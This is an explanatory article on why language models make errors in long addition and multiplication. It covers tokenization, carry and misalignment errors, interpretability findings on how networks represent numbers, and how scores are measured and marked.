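# Language models' errors in arithmetic and university physics, and what they show about capability

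## How a language model produces a number, and how its answers are marked

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use such models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, to write programs, answer questions and do mathematics. The models also make mistakes, some of which look elementary, such as a wrong sum, an invented fact or a failed university physics problem. How strongly these errors suggest that the models lack an ability people have depends on how a model produces an answer and how someone marks it.

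The errors are more interesting because the models are also capable of advanced mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that he found it working with Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that it is correct. Earlier that year OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open for more than half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

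In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without outside software, and most of these models already got some 20-digit sums wrong. Newer models do much better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 31 October 2026, with reasoning on. All three got every sum of 10, 30 and 100 digits right, but they still made errors at 300 and 1,000 digits. Systems that help to prove famous theorems still sometimes make mistakes in a procedure that children learn in primary school.

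### Tokens and forward passes

Software cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list, and a model processes these rather than individual letters. The list for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model on which Mohsenvand built the Sketchpad system, has 248,320 entries. Model families split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token, whereas newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes.

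The grouping usually starts from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, whereas people group from the right and write 1,234,567. In 1234567 the token 123 stands for 1,230,000, but with one more digit on the end of the number it stands for 12,300,000. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module built into Llama 3.1, points out that a digit's place value then depends on the length of the whole number. In an early experiment, Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, inserted commas to force the grouping to start from the right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then added much more accurately, although the sums were no easier.

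In one forward pass, the network processes the text so far from its first layer to its last and scores every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token with some randomness, usually from among the highest-scoring ones, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A 20-digit answer therefore takes 20 passes in a model with single-digit tokens and seven in a model that groups digits in threes. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how much computation one pass can do. Because token selection is partly random, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

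Writing from left to right is poorly suited to addition, because carries move from right to left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses the example 147 + 255. On paper, we start at the right, where 7 and 5 make 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 4, 5 and the carried 1 make 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Finally, 1, 2 and the carried 1 make 4, which gives 402. A model with single-digit tokens has to write the 4 first, but whether that digit should be a 4 or a 3 depends on a carry that starts in the last column. For example, 147 + 252 is 399 and 147 + 253 is 400, so a change of one in the last digit of the question changes every digit of the answer, including the first. A model with three-digit tokens avoids this problem here only because it has to produce all of 402 in a single pass. In longer sums, one group of digits can still depend on a carry from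 the next.

Experiments disagree on whether a model learns addition more easily when it writes the last digit first. This order might help because each digit then depends on only two digits of the question and one carry, while in the ordinary order a digit can also depend on later columns. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that small models trained in the ordinary order levelled off at slightly over 85% accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and that models trained on reversed answers did far better with fewer. But *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that the ordinary order was faster to learn in its own training set-up.

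### Written working, reasoning models and tools

One remedy is to let the model write out the columns, as a pupil would. The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called written working, or chain of thought. For 147 + 255, they would be the three column sums above. Each step is small enough for one forward pass or a few, and the model reads its own text back in, so the carries are already in its input when it writes 402.

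*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, measures how well models do when they must answer at once, without written working. It finds that models like GPT-5.5 correctly answer about half of questions that take people roughly three minutes, and that this length has doubled about once a year since 2019. For software tasks on which models may write as much working as they like, the corresponding length has doubled every 182 days. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ in kind, but Redwood Research attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within one pass. Models may do some of this reasoning before they write it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, point to evidence that a model's internal state already partly reflects the steps to come,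 though they still consider written steps crucial for tasks that combine several computations.

However, writing out steps helps a model only if the steps are good. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave two-, four- and six-digit sums to three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, asking once for the answer alone and once for the steps as well. The versions were saved after successive stages of training: imitation of example answers, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably right answers. On problems where the model finished both replies, only the last version gained significantly from writing steps, by 6.2 percentage points, and that gain did not differ significantly from the first version's. Dalton also gave each version's steps to the others, and all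 three versions answered more accurately from the last version's steps. The training seems to have improved the steps more than the model's use of them.

A reasoning model is trained to produce long written working before it answers, whether or not anyone asks for it. The user often never sees this working, so a prompt that asks for just the answer, like the one in *AI-rithmetic*, doesn't necessarily test the model without working. More working is not always better. On Mohsenvand's 220 addition and multiplication problems, Qwen3.5-0.8B got 23 right without written working and 3 with it. In all 217 failures with working, the model was still writing when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

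With tool use, other software does the calculation instead of the network. The model writes a calculator request, a short program or a web search query, and the software runs it and returns the result as text. The model still has to pose the right calculation and report the result. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it could run programs, was much more accurate than the models that could not, and that its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying its output. Scores with and without tools therefore measure different things, and a comparison that mixes them is of little use.

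### What a score measures

GPT-6.1 Sol got 18 of Mohsenvand's twenty 300-digit sums right. Mohsenvand gave the model each sum only once, so we can't tell from the score whether it would always get the other two wrong, or whether it gets any sum of that length right nine times in ten and happened to fail on those two.

A single percentage does not separate three questions: whether a model can ever get a question right, how often it does, and whether anything in the reply warns when it is wrong. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) draw a related distinction between outright failure and performance that looks adequate but proves unstable.

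To separate "ever" from "how often", testers ask each question several times and report two figures. With k attempts at each question, mean@k is the average accuracy over all the attempts, and pass@k is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once. Suppose that two models each make four attempts at four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | mean@4 | pass@4 |
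|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 right | 0 right | 0 right | 0 right | 25% | 25% |
| Model B | 1 right | 1 right | 1 right | 1 right | 25% | 100% |

Both models gave 4 right answers in 16 attempts, four at each of four questions. Model A's right answers were all to one question, which it has mastered. It seems unable to answer the other three, though four attempts are too few to be sure. Model B answered each question correctly once, so it can answer all of them, but not reliably.

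Guessing can produce a high pass@k. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Someone who guesses blindly among four options has p = 0.25, and so an expected pass@4 of about 68%. This problem is worst on multiple-choice tests. A 20-digit sum is almost impossible to guess, so even one success in four attempts is evidence of some ability. But four attempts that yield four different answers are of no use to a person who cannot tell which is right. In formal mathematics, Lean rejects flawed proofs, so one valid proof settles a theorem however many earlier attempts failed. A person who wants a sum generally asks once and accepts the answer. This explains some of the contrast between the results on theorems, which show what models can do at their best, and the results on sums, which show how often they make mistakes.

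Neither figure shows whether a user could tell that an answer was wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol made only three errors in Mohsenvand's test, but all three were completed answers in the same form as the correct ones, so a user would have had no reason to suspect them. Gemini 4 Argon missed eleven of the twenty 1,000-digit sums, but eight of those replies had run into the token limit. Mohsenvand reasonably scored both completed wrong answers and cut-off replies as wrong, but the cut-off replies could do much less harm because a user can see that they are incomplete.

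### Marking and contamination

All these figures depend on a person or program deciding which answers are right. This is nearly trivial for sums. The program in *AI-rithmetic* strips out commas, finds the string of digits closest to the true sum and requires an exact match. When the true sum is 1234, it accepts a reply that gives 1234 as a possible answer but 9999 as the final one, and it rejects "1 234" because of the space. Mohsenvand's program reads only the last boxed whole number, so it would give no credit for a right answer that the model later replaced. Such cases are presumably rare, but they show that even scores on sums depend on the marking rule.

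The marking rule matters far more for physics answers than for arithmetic. Suppose a question asks how fast a stone dropped from 20 metres is moving when it lands, with negligible air resistance. The speed is √(2gh), or 19.8 m/s if g = 9.8 m/s². A human examiner marks the answer using a mark scheme, a list of what earns credit. There might be one mark for equating the energy lost in falling with the energy of motion, one for the formula, and one for the number with its unit. A student who reasoned correctly but slipped at the end and wrote 18.9 m/s would earn two of the three marks.

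The other way of marking is to have a program compare the final result with a stored reference answer, within some tolerance if it is a number, or by algebra if it is a formula. Sometimes a second language model judges whether the two agree. Under this method, the script that ends in 18.9 gets no credit, and a reply that reaches 19.8 by invalid reasoning gets full credit. Automatic marking is cheap and applies the same rule thousands of times, so it suits benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but it can also reject a sound answer, such as 20 m/s from a reply that took g as 10. A score of 60% from an all-or-nothing program means that 40% of the final answers did not match, whereas 60% from an examiner may include a great deal of partial credit.

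A model's training data may contain the test questions or their answers. This is called contamination, and it can raise a score without any gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. Dalton searched Olmo's public post-training data for the test sums and found little exact overlap for sums of four and six digits, though they could still have appeared in the much larger body of text used in earlier training. The risk is negligible for long random sums. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and the web must contain nearly all of them, but there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a freshly drawn pair has almost certainly never appeared anywhere. The risk is greater for an examination paper that has been on a department's website for years with its solutions. A new paper avoids it only for models whose training ended before the paper came out.

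## Adding long numbers: the mistakes models make and their causes

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues at Google drew 100 pairs of equally long random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked each model all 10,000 sums in the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run programs. They also tried other wordings, but none gave significantly better results.

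Accuracy fell unevenly as the numbers grew, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones. Larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones. Beyond about 50 digits, every model was far less accurate than an ordinary calculator except the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run programs, which usually wrote a short Python script for the sum.

### Shifted numbers and missed carries

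Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns, both familiar from school. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456, or 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a misalignment error if at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. They did not require the rest to match, because models tend to make further mistakes after the first one. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

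The other pattern is the close-carry error, a carrying mistake in a column that sums to 9 or 10. In 147 + 252 = 399, the tens column sums to 9, so a model that wrongly carries a 1 begins its answer with 4 instead of 3. In 147 + 253 = 400, the tens column sums to 10, counting the 1 carried into it, so a model that misses the carry begins with 3 instead of 4. Bie and colleagues counted a close-carry error when the first wrong digit from the left was one too high and the column to its right summed to 9, or when the digit was one too low and that column summed to 10. A random wrong digit would meet this condition only about 2% of the time.

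| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that fit either pattern | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | mixed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mainly misaligned the numbers. Across all the models, 17,971 wrong answers fit at least one of these patterns and only 543 fit both. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, answers with a close-carry error usually had a few wrong digits, while those with a misalignment usually had mostly wrong digits.

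More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither pattern. Some models also produced what Bie and colleagues call runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the true sum and sometimes had thousands of digits.

### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it splits numbers into three-digit tokens starting from the left. In a six-digit number such as 123456, the tokens match the groups a comma would separate, so the first always represents thousands and the second units. At other lengths, the last token is shorter, which changes the place value of every token before it. Singh and Strouse's experiment with commas also supports this explanation.

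Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit pattern in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic has not published Claude's token list, but its token counter adds one token for every three digits. The pattern was absent in the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to process each digit as a separate token. The usual shift was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models, which is consistent with these token lengths.

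The models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so such tokens would not necessarily cure misalignment. Longer tokens may help a model align the digits because there are fewer tokens to match up, and the harm may come only from mixing long and short tokens in one number.

### How the risk of a missed carry adds up

Close-carry errors behave more like independent accidents. Suppose that a model gets every ordinary column right but slips on each close carry with probability p, whatever happened before. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

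(1 − p)^n

In a random sum, about one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. If p, the chance of a slip at each close carry, is 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99^15, or about 86%. If p is 0.05, that chance falls to about 46%. A slip rate that would be hard to notice on short sums therefore causes frequent errors on long ones.

To test the idea, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and excluded any answer that was wrong for another reason. They chose p for each model to match its overall error rate, so only the position of the errors could test the formula. If the slips are independent, the chance that a model gets exactly i close carries right and then slips is p(1 − p)^i, and the first slip should come early more often than late.

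The formula's predictions matched the results well for Gemma 3 27B and less closely for others. Several models were less likely to make an error on the last close carry than the formula predicts, and they were also generally more accurate on the final digits of an answer. This makes sense because a carry near the right-hand end depends on very few other columns. The formula also leaves out misalignment, so it can't give the overall accuracy of a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors are mostly misalignments.

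### Newer models

Bie and colleagues concluded that language models "are not finding reliable implementations for addition" and that making them larger is unlikely to fix this on its own. They argue that getting models to add without tools will require new designs, data and training methods. They also wonder whether language models are the wrong tool for any task that has a single correct answer.

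These conclusions came from models of 2025 and earlier, and the best models have improved a great deal since. In Mohsenvand's test of 31 October 2026, the models could write working at high reasoning settings, up to a limit of 32,768 tokens, and Mohsenvand describes no tools. Each model had 20 sums at each length:

| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits | Replies cut off at 1,000 digits |
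|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Twenty sums is a small sample, and a model that gets one sum in ten wrong would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. But the results at 1,000 digits make a high error rate at 100 digits unlikely for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A 1,000-digit sum has roughly 200 close carries. To get 19 in 20 of these sums right, GPT-6.1 Sol could make a mistake on only about one close carry in 4,000, even if it made no other kind of mistake.

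The zeros in the table are mostly due to models reaching the token limit before finishing their answers. The limit allows about 33 tokens per column of a 1,000-digit sum, which is not much for a model that writes out each step. But many of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers at 100 and 300 digits were complete.

We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from the written working. Bie and colleagues asked for the answer alone, although GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have used hidden reasoning before answering. We also don't know whether the newer models still make the same two mistakes. Mohsenvand did not sort the errors by type, but reports that the wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. A missed carry could explain the smallest differences, while the largest look more like the result of a shifted number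 or a dropped digit.

### Carrying as a noisy measurement

Sorting wrong answers shows in which columns errors are likely, but not what happens inside the network. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads and writes numbers one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers and had it answer without any written working. It got 28.1% of the sums entirely right. At the digit position they studied most closely, about 93% of its wrong digits were off by one.

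Their explanation rests on a quantity they call the carry potential. For any digit of the answer, take the columns to its right and add up the digits in each one, ignoring carries. Then divide the nearest column's total by 10, the next by 100, the next by 1,000 and so on, and add the results:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the nearest column, and the whole-number part of Φ is the correct carry. For the thousands digit of 4567 + 3432, the hundreds column adds to 5 + 4 = 9, the tens to 6 + 3 = 9 and the units to 7 + 2 = 9. The potential Φ is therefore 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, which rounds down to 0, so nothing carries and the answer is 7999. In 4567 + 3433, the units column adds to 10, so the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.010 = 1.000. A 1 carries, and the answer is 8000.

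Wen and colleagues propose that the network does not work out the carry column by column. Instead it estimates the potential in one go, with some random error, and rounds the estimate down. An error of 0.001 is enough to turn 0.999 into 1.000 and produce a wrong digit, whereas a potential of 0.5 leaves plenty of room on both sides. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

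Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number and the second covers estimates that reach the next one. Wen and colleagues fitted σ ≈ 0.05 to Qwen3-4B's errors. With that value, the formula gives these risks for the thousands digit:

| Sum | Carry potential | Correct carry | Predicted risk of error |
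|---|---|---|---|
| 4567 + 3032 = 7599 | 0.599 | 0 | almost 0% |
| 4567 + 3332 = 7899 | 0.899 | 0 | 2% |
| 4567 + 3432 = 7999 | 0.999 | 0 | 49% |
| 4567 + 3433 = 8000 | 1.000 | 1 | 50% |

The table only illustrates the formula. The fitted noise comes from sums of three 10-digit numbers, and the same model would presumably add two four-digit numbers with much less noise.

Qwen3-4B's errors followed the predicted pattern fairly well. They were common when the potential was near a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two, and the formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). The noise grew with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern, though the formula fit their errors slightly less well.

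Evidence also suggests that the network uses this quantity. Wen and colleagues found a direction in its internal values that corresponds to a larger carry, and shifted individual cases along it. The output digit changed from 4 to 5, or from 5 to 4, as they expected. Cases near a whole number needed a smaller shift than those farther away.

This account explains why models are more likely to get close carries wrong. A column that sums to 9 gives the next digit a potential between 0.9 and 1, and a column that sums to 10 gives it a potential between 1 and 1.1, so close carries are the cases within about 0.1 of the threshold of 1. The account also suggests that the number of carries matters less than how close they are. In 8888 + 8888, every column carries, but the potential at the thousands digit is 1.776, well above the threshold. In Dalton's results for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, accuracy at a given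 number of digits did not fall steadily as the longest chain of carries grew, which is consistent with this account.

The formula (1 − p)^n gives every close carry the same risk, but under Wen and colleagues' noise model the risk varies from about 2% to 50%, so p would be only an average. Their model's formula fits poorly at the right-hand end of a sum. If the units column totals exactly 10, the potential at the tens digit is exactly 1, and the formula predicts an error half the time. Yet several of the models in *AI-rithmetic* were unusually reliable on their last close carry. Wen and colleagues also found that the first and last digits of an answer do not follow the general pattern.

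### The right digit inside a wrong answer

If rounding causes the errors, the network may still contain the information it needs when it writes a wrong digit. To look for that information, Wen and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that make predictions from a network's internal values. On a balanced set of cases, a probe identified the digit the model was about to write 98.8% of the time and the correct digit 94.9% of the time. Other probes identified the ones digit of the column total with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%.

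The figure for the correct digit is less impressive than it seems, because the model's own digit is usually correct too. In a stricter test, replacing the model's digits with a probe's corrected 32% of the wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues did slightly better with a consistency check. One probe reads the column total and another estimates the carry potential. The program accepts the model's digit if it equals the column total plus a plausible carry, allowing for an error of 0.1 in the potential. Otherwise it calculates a new digit from the two probes. The check corrected 30% of the wrong digits and spoiled about 2% of the right ones. The share of correct digits rose from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%.

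With no allowance for error in the potential, the check repaired 44% of the wrong digits but spoiled 6% of the right ones, and the share of completely correct answers fell to 23.2%, below the starting point. So the network holds usable information about a substantial minority of the digits it gets wrong, but outsiders can't yet extract it accurately enough to make the model reliable. The carry is the weak part, since 96.0% of digits came out right when Wen and colleagues gave the check the true carry, against 90.5% when they gave it the true column total.

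### Helices and rough rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied a simpler case, in which each number is a single token and the model produces the whole answer in one forward pass. They tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the models store a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four circles, like clock hands running at different speeds. The positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. The network's internal values for a number a are roughly a weighted sum of a itself and the pairs cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), where T takes each of the four periods.

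To add two numbers, the model adds their turns around each circle. On the circle that repeats every 10, 27 is seven tenths of a turn and 48 is eight tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, 27 hundredths and 48 hundredths of a turn make 75 hundredths, so the model gets 75 without a separate step for carrying.

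Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal values for that number. Values from a run with the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.3 on average. Values calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.2, so the formula captures most of what the model uses. The researchers could not find the exact operation that turns two helices into a third, and the evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

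A digit that is off by one is not enough to show a carry error. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in more than 70% of cases, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits required a carry. A better explanation is that two numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, so the model can easily confuse them. *AI-rithmetic* gives stronger evidence of carry errors, because the off-by-one digits it reports clustered next to columns that summed to 9 or 10.

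Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a less orderly process. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, again with single-token numbers. In their account, the models rely on many rough rules, each held by an individual neuron, one of the network's small computing units. In 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different features of the problem, such as whether the first number is even. The model answers 158 because the rules together give that number the highest score, though no single rule is enough to identify it.

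In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell by less on other sums. When they compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, they found that relevant rules were present in both, but gave the correct number slightly less support in the wrong ones.

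These two accounts are closer than they first appear. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 as a rough rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as a reading from the circle that repeats every 10. They disagree about whether all the parts form one procedure, and neither side has settled this. The helix account lacks its central step. The rule account depends on categories that people chose, and Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped a category by more than 60%.

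Both studies leave long sums largely unexplained, because when the whole answer is one token, no carry has to pass between tokens and no columns can be misaligned. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with single-digit tokens might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that such models must need extra steps. The carry potential applies to long sums, but nobody has an equally detailed account of misalignment. All of this work concerns open models much weaker than GPT-5 or its successors.

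### Whether a network can add exactly

Bie and colleagues point out that a standard network can in principle add exactly, so the errors do not come from a basic limit of the technology. Two experiments with very small models show what is missing in practice.

Qwen3.5-0.8B got none of Mohsenvand's 100 long sums right on its own. Mohsenvand then trained a small add-on for it and used an ordinary program to give it one column at a time, starting from the right. The model receives only the two digits and the incoming carry. It works out the column's sum and carry, and the program writes both down. The model handles all 242 possible inputs correctly. With this setup, it got all 100 sums right, up to 1,000 digits, and Mohsenvand proved that the method works at any length as long as the surrounding program is correct. The layout prevents both of the common errors by keeping the digits aligned and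 supplying each carry before the model needs it.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) kept the usual format, in which the model reads the whole sum and replies with only the final number. Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code designed an adding mechanism and wrote it directly into two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, as extra components, five times for each model. All ten versions got every test sum right, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits. The original 1.5B model got 2% or fewer right at every length from 17 digits up.

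Ordinary training did much worse. When Rivadeneira Quintero also trained the 1.5B model on 25,600 example sums of up to 12 digits, it got 91.5% of sums right at those lengths, 13% at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30. A network of this size can evidently implement a good adding procedure, but the model did not learn one from these examples.

Even the written-in adders can fail when five to eight neighbouring columns, depending on the version, each sum to 9, because a carry from the right then has to pass through all of them. A run of five such columns occurs in only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums, so a test on random numbers would almost never reveal the fault.

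## Why multiplication is harder than addition

Adding two numbers takes one small sum per column, and the carry is never more than 1. Long multiplication also goes column by column, but a column can hold several products of digits, and the carries can be much larger. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units, a₁ and b₁ the tens, and so on. Column k of the answer collects every product of two digits whose positions add up to k:

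sₖ = a₀bₖ + a₁bₖ₋₁ + … + aₖb₀

To this total we add rₖ₋₁, the carry from the column to the right. The last digit of the result goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry:

digit = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

next carry = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) ÷ 10, rounded down

In 99 × 99, the units column is 9 × 9 = 81, so we write 1 and carry 8. The tens column is the sum of two products, 81 + 81 = 162, and adding the carried 8 gives 170, so we write 0 and carry 17. The hundreds column is 81 + 17 = 98, so we write 8 and carry 9, which gives 9801.

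With longer numbers, the columns are tallest in the middle. For 2345 × 6789 = 15,920,205 they are:

| Column | Digit products | Total | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5×9 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Tens | 5×8 + 4×9 | 76 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 5×7 + 4×8 + 3×9 | 94 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Thousands | 5×6 + 4×7 + 3×8 + 2×9 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Ten thousands | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 11 | 2 | 7 |
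| Hundred thousands | 3×6 + 2×7 | 32 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Millions | 2×6 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The thousands digit depends on all eight digits in the question, through four products in its own column and six more that affect it through the carry. The digits further left also depend on all eight, but a rough estimate often gives the leading digits because the effect of the low columns shrinks tenfold with each step to the left. For example, 2300 × 6800 is 15,640,000, which already has the right first two digits. The digits at the right-hand end need only a few products, while the middle digits need many and can't be found with a rough estimate.

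*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much pairs of input digits reveal about the digits of a product. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, their last digits completely determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. The same pairs remove only about 10% of the uncertainty about the product's second-to-last digit and about 9% of the uncertainty about its second digit. A model can therefore get the first and last digits right without doing most of the multiplication.

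As numbers get longer, the work of multiplying them also grows faster than the work of adding them. Adding two 15-digit numbers takes 15 column sums, while multiplying them takes 225 single-digit multiplications. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the strongest models got more than half of products right up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy dropped sharply at four, and all of the models failed at 15.

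Some models store numbers as positions on circles, which gives them a shortcut for addition. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that multiplication has no such shortcut. If each circle can record only a limited number of positions, every part of the answer depends on many parts of both inputs, and the work amounts to the same sums of digit products as in long multiplication.

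Kreitner and colleagues also gave the same models both kinds of problem, 500 of each, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They told the models not to use tools, though they could not check what the commercial ones did. These are the shares of exactly right answers:

| Model | Reasoning | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 21 |
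| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6% | 20.2% | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 11,901 |

Multiplication was far harder than addition for every model when it wrote little or no working. With long working, GPT-5 was nearly as accurate at multiplication as at addition, but it used almost 9,000 tokens per product. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote even more working and still got most products wrong.

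### What a small network has to learn

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied why it is so hard for a network to multiply without writing out intermediate steps. They trained very small, two-layer networks from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The networks wrote each number with its units digit first, which makes carrying easier.

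A network trained in the ordinary way, on only multiplication questions and their answers, got about 1% of whole answers right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. Neither more training nor a 12-layer network helped. The network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, then the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit.

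A second network of the same size learned from examples that at first included the written steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. This network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

Bai and colleagues then looked at how the successful network multiplied. In the first layer, each attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, mostly combined one digit of the first number with one digit of the second. The network stored the results at the positions of earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieved the ones it needed. For example, for the hundreds digit, the network stored a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, and a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂. The researchers could also read the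 column total, including the carry, from this network's internal values much more accurately than from those of the network that failed.

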